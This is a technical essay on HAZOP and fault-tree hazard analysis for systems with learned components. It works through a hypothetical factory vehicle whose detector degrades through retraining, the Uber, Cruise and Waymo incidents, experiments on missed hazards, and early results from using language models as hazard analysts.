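In the 2001 edition of its HAZOP standard, IEC acknowledges that HAZOP considers the parts of a system individually, and that a serious hazard sometimes involves an interaction between several of them. It suggests studying such a hazard in more detail with event trees or fault trees. But the events in a fault tree may come from a HAZOP, as they did for Dong and colleagues. If each team assumes that the other method will find the interactions, nobody may look for them.

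The same edition adds two limitations that apply directly to the override log. The first is that HAZOP considers only parts that appear in the design documents, and a drawing of the AGV might not include the supplier's retraining process. The second is that unforeseen effects of small local modifications on other parts of a system have caused many accidents. A team can address this by tracing a deviation's implications from one part to the next, but "in practice this is frequently not done".

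### Khlaaf's case against hardware methods

Khlaaf (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, arguing that techniques from hardware safety do not suit AI. Her examples are fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts with the failure of one part and traces its effects forward.

She first distinguishes random failures from systematic ones. An electronic part may fail at random, for instance because of radiation, and engineers can measure how often this happens. Software failures are systematic: they have a definite cause in the design, and only a change to the design or something similar will remove them. One of her examples is a race condition, where two threads of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. Measuring random failures won't reveal a design problem like this,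 and a method that focuses on failed parts will also miss behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole.

Software engineers usually deal with systematic failures through rigorous design and checking. Khlaaf thinks this is not enough for machine learning, because the design of a model "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn".

That describes the AGV well. Its retrained detector has a systematic problem, so a fresh copy would miss the same people. The training images changed during those six months, which changed what the network learned, although nobody altered the network's design.

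Her objection to fault trees seems too broad, though. The logic of a tree doesn't require random failures, so "override log biases retraining" can be an event just as "brake line ruptured" can. Randomness matters when the analyst assigns a probability to the event, and her objection is strong there because nobody has a failure rate for a retraining process. Much of her criticism concerns FMEA, which is more closely tied to parts than a fault tree is. Her objection has less force against HAZOP, which doesn't require failure rates. For interactions between subsystems, she recommends methods such as STPA, which analysts use to find unsafe commands in a system's control loops.

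### What the two methods can do about interactions

The HAZOP team's worksheet has been poor so far, and a better team would improve on it. HAZOP has always examined flows between parts, and IEC considers it particularly useful for flows of materials, people or data. The design documents should also describe how the system interacts with its operators and possibly with its environment. In the 2016 edition, IEC lists communication and interfaces among the likely things to examine in a computer-based system. The override log is a flow of data from the operators to the supplier, so it is a normal node.

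Whether the team finds the hazard then depends largely on how it words the log's design intent. If the intent is "record every override", there is no deviation. If it is "record false stops", the guide word "other than" gives "the entry is for a stop where a person was present". The team asks what would follow, and someone who knows about the retraining replies that the detector would learn to ignore people beside pallets. This discussion could take five minutes. The standard permits both wordings because it defines design intent as the designer's "desired, or specified" range of behaviour, and the supplier specified a record of overrides but wanted a record of false stops.

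This also weakens the argument from the number of pairs. In the override case, one deviation leads to the next, so a team can follow the chain forward without listing any pairs. The large number of pairs matters for hazards that need two unrelated deviations at once, like the late report and the oily floor.

HAZOP practitioners have other ways to look beyond a single node. Primatech, a consultancy, describes "global nodes", which represent the whole process and help teams find scenarios they might miss by concentrating on individual nodes. Guiochet applies guide words to the conditions that must hold when a person and a robot do something together. One condition for standing up is that the robot is in front of the patient. If "no" is applied to this condition, the robot is in the wrong position when the patient tries to stand, and the patient could fall. For the AGV, a condition for using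 the log in training is that an override means nobody was there, and applying "no" to it would reveal the problem directly.

Good teams also question the design itself. Lihou (1990) reports that HAZOP teams "not infrequently" ask questions such as why a design is the best way to achieve its aim, but that more often they slavishly follow the classical sequence and do not ask them.

Fault trees can also help here, because an analyst tracing a command fault follows the wrong signal upstream from a part that works correctly to the signal's source. Stamatelatos and colleagues claim that risk assessments with fault trees have found weaknesses that some of the best experts missed. They stress severe scenarios that emerge from several probable and nearly harmless events, and they think such combinations are often worse for safety than a single rare event. An override, a wrong label and a person standing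 behind a pallet are each nearly harmless. The claim comes from a foreword, with no count of how many such scenarios the analysts missed, but it is plausible for combinations of events already in the tree.

Finally, a team may not need to find every route to a hazard. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that engineers can often prevent whole classes of accident without predicting each scenario, just as a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it could sink. They find the sociologist Charles Perrow too pessimistic in arguing that some accidents are unavoidable when a system's parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly linked that a disturbance spreads quickly.

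A speed limit would do this for the AGV. Braking distance falls with the square of the speed, so at 0.75 metres per second the vehicle would stop in about a quarter of a metre. If it slowed to that speed beside every tall pallet, it would not hit someone who stepped out 0.8 metres ahead, whether the detector had missed them because of the override log, dark clothing or a dead camera. A team that had never thought about the log could still recommend the limit after considering "no report of a person behind a pallet". The override loop also takes months to become dangerous, so its parts are not tightly linked by Perrow's definition, and the factory has plenty of time to notice.

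### What the methods can express and what they prompt

One way to separate the two kinds of limit is to check whether each method can record the override case once someone has described it. Both can, HAZOP as a row in a worksheet and fault tree analysis as a cut set. If a team missed this hazard, the main reason would be that the method's questions didn't lead them to it.

The methods are also limited in what they can express, and most of these limits are in the fault tree. A standard tree can't contain a loop or an event that is partly true. It can include the detector's loss of sensitivity as an event but can't show how that loss develops. A HAZOP worksheet is written in ordinary sentences, so a team can describe almost anything in it, but they can't use those sentences to calculate when the detector will become dangerous. The short formula at the start, 0.95 × 0.9⁶, is better for that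 than either method. To know how often to check the detector, a factory would need a model of that kind with measured numbers.

A fault tree analyst keeps asking for causes, but has a good reason to stop at the detector. A HAZOP team asks about departures from intent, so it depends on someone having stated that intent well. Carlucci and colleagues similarly object that HAZOP assumes well-defined nodes with clear intent. Neither method includes the questions "Who will use this record later?" and "What will the operators be doing after a month of this?" A facilitator could easily add both to the next meeting, but it is much harder to know which other questions are missing.

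### What a learned component adds

Interaction hazards predate machine learning, and none of Leveson's examples above requires a neural network. Learned components make these hazards harder to find for two main reasons.

The first is that much of a learned component's behaviour at its interfaces is unstated. Suppose the detector sends the path planner a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each possible person, and the planner slows the AGV for any score above 0.3. A person half hidden by a pallet gets a score of 0.45 before the detector is retrained and 0.25 afterwards, so the AGV no longer slows down. Both detectors comply with the interface document, which specifies only that the score is between 0 and 1 and that higher means more confident. The planner relied on a pattern in the old detector's scores that nobody had written down. Leveson points out that a component can't fail unless there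 is a requirement, stated or assumed, that it doesn't meet.

The other reason is that a learned component can depend on data that the rest of the system produces. Operators who keep pressing a button on the AGV don't change how its brakes work, but they do change its detector once the supplier retrains it on the log. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* that traditional hazard analysis suited systems that do not learn or adapt, and that systems with AI can create risk even when every component behaves as intended.

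A HAZOP team can include the retraining process among its nodes, as Qi and colleagues do with their lifecycle level. The links they propose run upwards, from a mistake in training to the vehicle's behaviour. The override case also needs a link in the other direction, from the vehicle's behaviour on the shop floor to the next set of training data.

Once someone has drawn that link, the hazard is fairly easy to control. In the first month's log, 40 of the 990 "false stops" show a person. The factory could have someone check 100 of these images at random. The sample would have about a 98% chance of including at least one person, although the checker would still have to spot a head behind a pallet. The factory could also stop retraining the detector. The detector would then get no worse, but the AGV would keep stopping for coats, and the operators would keep pressing the button.

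## Accidents and incidents examined with the two methods

The override case is a hypothetical built to fit the argument, and real accidents are less tidy. Three incidents with automated cars have official or first-hand records detailed enough to compare what happened with what a HAZOP worksheet or a fault tree could have contained. Like the AGV, the cars are steered by software using cameras and lidar, and their designers added protections against software errors.

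### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's driving software, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains a second-by-second record of the software's output.

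The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. From then on, the software kept relabelling her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
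| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's way |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that anything labelled "other" would stay where it was. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even with that label, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it didn't do so by default for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could only infer a crossing from their movement, which it could track only while the label stayed the same.

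At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted a collision that it could avoid only by braking hard. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in this situation, without alerting the operator, because the company was worried about false alarms. After that second, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was designed to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. The operator had a television programme streaming on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact but turned the wheel only 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

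The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when a British test centre recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard version of the SUV also either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

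Most of the technical parts worked as Uber had designed them, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The operator, however, broke Uber's rule against using a phone, and the NTSB names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The crash is therefore not a clear example of an accident without failures, although the hazard she was supposed to guard against came largely from the design.

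A HAZOP team would naturally choose the flow of labels from the classifier to the path predictor as a node. Applying "other than" to the label gives "person labelled as a bicycle", which the team could easily dismiss because the car should avoid bicycles too. The worse problem was that the label kept changing, and the software discarded the object's tracking history each time. To find this, the team would have had to pick tracking history as a property and apply "no" to it, giving "no history for an object that has been in view for three seconds". Anyone who knew the software could then have explained the cause, because it discarded the history by design. This link seems the most likely to be missed, because the two parts it connects each look reasonable alone.

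The suppressed braking would have been much easier to find. "Late" is a standard guide word, the cause was in the design, and a car at 44 mph travels about 20 metres in the one second for which braking was suppressed. The worksheet would have listed only the operator as a safeguard, and the operator got no alert until that second had passed.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds indicates that removing the one-second delay alone would have helped only a little, while earlier recognition or harder braking would have helped far more. When the software predicted the collision, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Tempe police determined that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. But Uber had limited the software to 0.71 g and to a gradual build-up. If the SUV had started braking immediately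 within those limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph.

In a fault tree, the collision needs three events under an AND gate: the software doesn't brake in time, the operator doesn't intervene, and the Volvo system doesn't brake. The third was certain because Uber had disabled that system, which left only the software and the operator, and these weren't independent. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor an automated system less well when it rarely fails. Suppose, with partly invented figures, that the software mishandles one crossing in 1,000 and the operator is inattentive 5% of the time. The joint probability is 0.00005. If Uber cut the software's error rate tenfold but the operator then looked away 34% of the time, as this operator did while the car was moving, the joint probability would be 0.000034, only about a third lower.

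After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, removed the suppression and left the Volvo system on. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That version also classified her correctly and allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, so the result doesn't show how much the retained history contributed.

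### The Cruise pull-over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi began to brake a quarter of a second before hitting her, ran over her and stopped. It then set off again and dragged her about six metres.

Cruise (2024) filed a partly redacted root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent with the California Public Utilities Commission. Exponent relied on Cruise's documents and data, and did not have time to evaluate every relevant aspect of the software. It considers that the taxi may have been unable to avoid the first impact, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided it either, but that an attentive driver would have known they had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

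The taxi's second movement followed from a series of steps:

1. After a collision, the software chose between responses of different severity. An emergency stop would have kept the taxi where it was. A less severe response, the "outermost lane stop", moved it away from traffic.
2. The choice depended partly on which side of the taxi had been hit, and the software worked this out from its tracking data just before impact. The woman was on the ground, and only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view of the relevant lidar sensors. The software recorded a side impact.
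3. It therefore chose the outermost lane stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the position.
4. The taxi drove off, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which triggered an immediate stop. The software had briefly detected her legs under the taxi but never classified or tracked them.

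Exponent found that no detected hardware or software faults contributed to the accident. The pull-over worked as designed, but the map and the recorded location of the impact were wrong. Whether the location error counts as a failure depends on what Cruise required of its collision detector, and parts of that information are redacted in the published analysis.

A tree for "taxi hits a person" would have ended before the dragging began. The analyst would have needed a different top event:

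- Taxi drives off with a person beneath it (AND)
  - A person is beneath the taxi after a collision
  - The software records a side impact
  - The software rejects the taxi's current position

The first of these three events makes the second more likely, because the lidar has difficulty tracking someone on the ground directly in front of the taxi. According to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Cruise wrote in its recall of 950 vehicles that the problem could occur with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". A person in that position is also in great danger if the taxi moves. The position is not unusual, since people often fall when a car hits them. An analyst would probably have missed the link between the first two events, and so might have expected all three to coincide very rarely.

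A HAZOP team could have found the hazard without knowing the lidar's field of view. Guiochet applies guide words to the conditions for an action, which suits the pull-over well. One condition is that nobody is under the taxi or against it. Applying "no" to this gives "someone is under the taxi when it pulls over", and the team would then ask how the software could detect that. But a team concerned with preventing collisions might treat the collision as the end of the scenario and never examine the pull-over as a node.

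The software had a sensible protection against wrong labels, though this did not help when the position was wrong. When deciding how to respond to a collision, the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person. Exponent therefore concludes that the intermittent classification of the woman did not contribute to the second movement.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

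On 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stayed where they were when they should have moved, the opposite of what Cruise's taxi did. A power cut had affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed the answers and added to congestion.

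Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California commission that a car that asks for confirmation waits until a remote worker replies, which normally happens promptly. The company detected some dark traffic lights as early as noon, but they caused no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise well above the usual volume, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car continued by itself. The total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark lights by an unknown amount.

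The city's account is less reassuring. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars by hand, while the city documented at least four. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. The city admits that its records were not designed to measure this, and that it can be hard to separate the cars' effects from those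 of the power cut.

Each car behaved as Waymo had designed it to, stopping at a dark junction and waiting when in doubt. A HAZOP of one car would probably include the row "late confirmation", with a car waiting at a junction as the consequence and staff usually answering promptly as the safeguard. A team would reasonably rate this as a nuisance.

The rating changes if the team makes the remote assistance centre a node. "More requests than usual" is among the most ordinary HAZOP deviations, and a power cut is an obvious cause. The team would probably miss that several hundred cars, rather than one, could send requests at once, because the diagram of a car shows only one connection to the centre.

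The number of cars matters because a queue grows abruptly once requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 remote workers take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. At 36 requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At 44, the queue grows by four a minute, and after 50 minutes 200 cars are waiting about five minutes each. The queue would eventually level off, since a waiting car makes no new requests. This would fit a system that worked from noon until late afternoon and then quickly ran into difficulty. A factory that adds AGVs while keeping a single remote operator could cross the same kind of threshold without changing any of the vehicles.

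Stopped cars can also cause further stops. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. It suggests this is hard to do with a system that treats each car as independent.

A fault tree for "ambulance blocked" would have had two branches under an AND gate: a car stops in the ambulance's way, and nobody moves it soon enough. The power cut belongs under both branches because it increased the number of stopped cars, and the hotline for getting them moved was overloaded in the same hours. An analyst who estimated each branch's probability from an ordinary Saturday and multiplied the two would have got a figure that was much too low.

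An analysis of AI agents could have the same gap. Suppose a company ran hundreds of software agents that were meant to work in isolation but could exchange messages and act together. An analysis of any single agent would leave out the most important fact, which is that the agents could coordinate.

### What the companies had analysed beforehand

An accident is poor evidence against the methods if the company never carried out a proper analysis. Uber's crash comes closest to this case. The NTSB found that Uber's test division had no safety department, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. It listed inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the factors that contributed to the crash.

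Uber already had much of the information that an analysis team would have needed. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Operators trained with motorised dummies that crossed this way, but the software made no allowance for people who intended to do so. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using their phones and dismissed nine of them. Yet in the autumn of 2017, it reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. A software engineer, an operator and a supervisor would have had a good chance of connecting these facts in a HAZOP meeting. The crash therefore looks mostly like a failure to analyse the system, although even a diligent team might have missed the lost tracking history.

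There is less evidence on Cruise. Exponent studied the accident. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report accompanies Exponent's analysis, studied what Cruise had told regulators and expressly left the company's safety processes to engineering experts. Neither investigation established whether a team had examined the pull-over and missed the hazard or whether nobody had examined it.

Cruise's 2022 safety report gives an idea of how the company thought about safety. It defined five "degraded states", from a minor malfunction that can wait until the end of the day to a total loss of the main driving functions. Each has a suitable response, such as returning to base or stopping in the lane. Cruise defined a degraded state as the presence of one or more failures, so a taxi that had no failures but had misidentified where it was hit was not in any of these states. The taxi entered one only when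 the wheel sensors disagreed, 5.8 seconds after the impact. The scheme seems a reasonable way to handle failures, but it managed safety through failed components, a limitation that Leveson describes. That is a weakness of method, though the scheme is neither a HAZOP nor a fault tree.

Waymo had clearly considered dark traffic lights, because its cars had a procedure for them. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it is now adapting them to its current scale. This suggests that as its fleet grew, Waymo kept an assumption that had been sound for a small one. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar diagnosis in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, calling the episode an "operational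 management failure".

An early HAZOP could have been correct and still have gone out of date, even though no component had changed. The remedy is to repeat the analysis when the number of vehicles passes some limit. Both methods allow this, but neither has a built-in trigger for it. San Francisco is asking regulators for something similar. It wants companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, test them in exercises with the city, and update them as the fleets or service areas expand. Waymo has since added two features that treat the fleet as one system: an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a whole region as having lost power.

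### Hindsight

A fault tree drawn after an accident always contains the accident, because the analyst already knows the top event and which branches to develop, and stops once the tree explains what happened. The HAZOP rows and tree branches proposed for these three cases all benefit from the same hindsight. They show that a team could have recorded the hazards using these methods, but they don't show that a team would have found them.

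Before the Tempe crash, the hazards could have looked quite different. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and 25 of these were rear-end collisions. NTSB does not attribute them to needless braking, but a team that read this list in early 2018 might well have worried most about cars braking for no reason, and suppressing the brakes for a second would have looked like a way to reduce that hazard. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45.

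The fairest way to judge an analysis is probably to use only the facts available before the accident. By this standard, the Waymo case was the most foreseeable. In June 2025, dispatchers struggled to get through on the company's hotline, making five calls over 38 minutes without an effective response. According to Mexico Business News, officials had documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and impeding traffic before Waymo won approval for its commercial service in August 2023. The Cruise hazard was harder to foresee in detail, because it depended on a mislabelled map and a person whom the lidar could hardly detect. But a team could have listed "someone is under the taxi when it pulls over" as a hazard at the start of its analysis without knowing either fact.

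Even then, the row would have had to stand out, because a large worksheet has hundreds of rows and a team can't treat every one as urgent. It makes more sense to count a hazard as caught only if the analysis led someone to change the system's design or how the company operated it. Otherwise, someone looking back could call HAZOP a success even if "late confirmation" had been in Waymo's worksheet for years with a low rating.

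The three cases also can't show how often the methods succeed, because when a HAZOP finds a hazard and engineers remove it, there is no crash to investigate. A proper test would need the HAZOP worksheets and fault trees made before each event, and those from similar systems that had no accident.

Accidents are more useful for finding new hazards than for judging past analyses. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after the cars mishandled a blackout, regulators should demand proof that they would cope with an earthquake. A HAZOP team could start by changing the guide word in the Waymo row from "late" to "no". If an earthquake also took down the mobile network, the cars' requests might never reach the remote staff, and hiring more staff would not help. The team would have to decide what a car should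 do at a junction where the traffic lights are out if it gets no answer, and how a fire crew could move it without calling anyone.

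## What expert teams miss, and whether language models help

Accidents can't show how many hazards a team would have overlooked, but experimenters can get closer to an answer by removing part of an analysis and checking whether people notice. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) did this in *Fault Trees* with a fault tree for a car that won't start.

### A tree with missing branches

The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students saw either this tree or one of two pruned versions, each with only three of the named branches and "all other problems". They imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. Their instructions included a warning that the named categories probably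 left something out.

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe a study in which students used a fault tree to judge the causes of delays from a car failing to start. One group's tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Students with the full tree attributed 39% of delays to those three branches and 7.8% to "other". Because the missing causes belonged under "other", its share should have risen to 46.8% for the pruned tree, but it only doubled. The students moved about a fifth of the missing share to "other" and spread the rest over the three remaining branches. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

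The experimenters repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. The mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the earlier participants. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, which reports a later experiment, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, although they still didn't adjust completely.

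The results of the 1978 experiment indicate how little weight people give to causes they aren't shown. They don't indicate how many hazards people fail to find, because nobody had to name a missing cause. In one way this is more worrying, because even a mechanic, who knows that ignition systems fail, can underweight that cause when it isn't shown.

A more innocent explanation is that someone who sees no ignition branch might reasonably count a dead spark plug under "other engine problems". Another is that they might trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested both explanations against availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. They found that availability was the broad cause and that ambiguity between branches added to it.

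The students and mechanics at least had an "other" box to remind them of causes not shown. The AGV's fault tree has no such box, so its total of 1.1 collisions per 100,000 encounters is calculated as if every cause missing from the tree had a probability of zero.

### How much one reviewer finds

In two experiments run from Poznan University of Technology, participants received a software specification that described, step by step, how users and a program should interact. They had an hour to come up with events that could interrupt those steps, such as a customer trying to pay with an expired card. Half worked however they liked, while the others applied eleven HAZOP guide words to each step. The first experiment had 18 students. The second had 82 professionals, 64 of whom produced usable results.

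On average, reviewers found between 15% (professionals without guide words) and 26% (students with guide words) of the known events in the steps they covered. Guide words raised the share in both experiments but slowed reviewers down by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5. The share can't have risen by a factor of much more than 1.7 (26/15), so guide words probably didn't increase the number of events found per hour. The slower review is usually worthwhile for a safety team, because the team has to cover the whole design anyway and a missed hazard does more harm than a long meeting. The reviewers were still learning the method, so practised ones might be faster.

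The "known events" were all the events that any participant found, except those the experimenters rejected. Events that nobody thought of aren't counted, so the true completeness must be lower. The low averages also show that repeatability was poor, because everyone would have scored 100% if the reviewers had all listed the same events.

A group should find more events than one person would. If each reviewer had an independent 20% chance of finding any given event, five reviewers would find about two-thirds of them (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Five real reviewers would probably find fewer, because some events are easier to spot than others and several people would find the same obvious ones. The experiments didn't include teams. In a HAZOP meeting, one person's remark may prompt another's, or everyone may follow the first speaker.

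The experimenters rejected 1,593 of the 4,024 entries, many of them because the program could not have detected the event and so could not have reacted to it. That rule is sensible for writing software requirements, but it leaves out a kind of event that matters a great deal for a learned component. On the AGV, it would exclude "the detector doesn't report a person", because nothing in the vehicle's software would register the miss.

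*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) asserts that five experienced engineers who analyse the same system will construct five different fault trees. That fits the Poznan results, but no experiment backs the assertion. Neither the car nor the software specification contained a learned component, so applying these results to the AGV requires an argument about why people overlook things.

### How hazards drop out of an analysis

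A HAZOP team works from drawings and can easily overlook what they omit, like the missing branches of the tree. On the AGV, the team could overlook the supplier's retraining process. Engineers have seen brakes fail in many ways, so the team could fill in much of the missing detail about brakes from memory, but a box labelled "person detection" would bring much less to mind.

People then rely on what they have seen happen. Slovic and colleagues cite a study in which flood plain residents treated the largest recent flood as the upper limit on future losses. Staff at a factory whose earlier vehicles followed a magnetic track will remember vehicles that stopped or left the track, but not one that reacted to people a little less each month.

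An analysis also tends to stop at the boundary between companies. The AGV's supplier might study the detector up to the point where it reports a person, while the factory studies the vehicle from that point on. The factory owns the override button and the supplier does the retraining, so neither study covers the whole loop.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) reports a similarly narrow focus in software companies, where people trying to anticipate harm from machine learning generally concentrate on the model and overlook the safeguards, monitoring and human oversight around it. This work often falls to developers with no expertise in safety engineering.

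No single expert could cover everything, even with the best drawings. Siddique divides competence in safety engineering into five parts: technical knowledge, knowledge of the standards, experience of how systems fail in use, understanding of the setting, and judgement about risk. Few people are strong in all five, so companies assemble teams. On the AGV, an operator knows that some of the overridden stops were for real people, and a data engineer knows how the supplier uses the overrides. Each fact may seem too obvious to mention. A larger team can bring the two facts together, but it can't supply what the network has learned from its images, because nobody knows that.

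Reviewers' attention is also limited. The Poznan reviewers who used guide words would have needed over three hours, at their median speed, to review the full specification of 156 steps. They found about 48% of the valid events with the word "no" and less than 1% with "as well as". They may have lost patience as they went down the list, which began with "no", but "no" is also the easiest word to apply.

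A learned component adds worksheet rows for data collection and labelling, and retraining it means repeating the review. If the supplier retrains the detector every month, a conscientious factory would go through the worksheet twelve times a year. Nearly every row would look the same as the month before, and by the fifth review the team would probably be copying its old answers, which makes a gradual decline easy to miss. HAZOP software can make copying easier. Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur (2024), in *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools*, reviewed 18 programs, six of which offer libraries of stored deviations and causes. Such libraries reduce typing and make studies more consistent, but they don't identify hazards that nobody has stored.

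A team that misses a hazard rarely finds out. Slovic and colleagues observe that bad drivers make trip after trip without an accident, which convinces them that they drive well. Suppose an overlooked hazard on the AGV injures someone once in 50 vehicle-years. A factory with five vehicles would wait ten years on average for the first injury. By then the supplier would have retrained the detector 120 times, and most of the team might have changed jobs. The team could learn faster from accidents at other factories, but according to Siddique, companies usually keep their incident databases closed to outsiders because of liability and intellectual property concerns.

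The team's confidence is a poor substitute for this feedback. Slovic and colleagues describe seven internationally known geotechnical engineers who predicted how high an embankment would be when its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges contained it. If the predictions had been independent and the engineers good judges of their own uncertainty, the chance of this would have been one in 128. The predictions weren't independent, since they all concerned the same embankment, but the members of a HAZOP team also study a single design and can all be surprised by the same thing.

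Large fault tree studies have had the same problem. A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 assessment of nuclear accidents, was certain that the study understated its margins of error but could not say by how much.

### Language models as extra analysts

A language model could help with some of this. It doesn't tire over a long worksheet, it is cheap, and its training text covers far more industries than any five-person team has worked in. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) also hope that it can avoid engineers' confirmation bias, their tendency to look for signs that a design is safe.

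Early results were mixed. Siddique reports that Diemert and Weber, in 2023, found useful information in 64% of a model's responses to hazard analysis questions. Raeisdanaei and colleagues summarise the same study as finding that less than half of the output was correct. Both could be true, because a response can be useful and still contain mistakes. In a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 proposed in an STPA, which analyses control loops.

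HAZOP results look worse. According to Siddique, S. Qi and colleagues (not the Qi of HILLS) evaluated four leading models in 2025 and found that between 19% and 37% of the scenarios they generated made sense. Collier and colleagues, also in 2025, found that models were adequate at the creative part of identifying hazards but struggled with quantitative risk assessment.

That weakness affects more than the probabilities in a fault tree. A model could easily suggest that a person might step out from behind a pallet, but working out whether the AGV could stop in time takes a small calculation, like the one for the collision at the corner. A model that gets this calculation wrong may list the right event but conclude that the AGV would stop in time.

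Restricting the model to smaller tasks seems to help. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a tool in which the model first turns a short account of the system into a fuller description and a set of requirements. After an engineer reviews these, the model proposes hazards using passages retrieved from a collection of safety documents. In a small manufacturing case study, the tool produced better hazards than an off-the-shelf model and took less of the experts' time than traditional workshops, but the result was less complete than what experts produced by themselves.

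The case study is the closest of these to a factory AGV, and its result is fairly encouraging, provided that the factory spends the saved time looking for what the tool missed. If the factory holds fewer workshops instead, its analysis will be cheaper but less complete.

Commercial products were less advanced in 2024. Only two of the 18 programs that Elhosary and colleagues reviewed used AI, and only one of those used a language model. That program takes a description of a node and returns related incidents, questions for the team and a filled-in HAZOP table. Users complained about invented information and poor accuracy. Accuracy also fell when a design differed from the examples provided, so the program may be less accurate for a new kind of vehicle.

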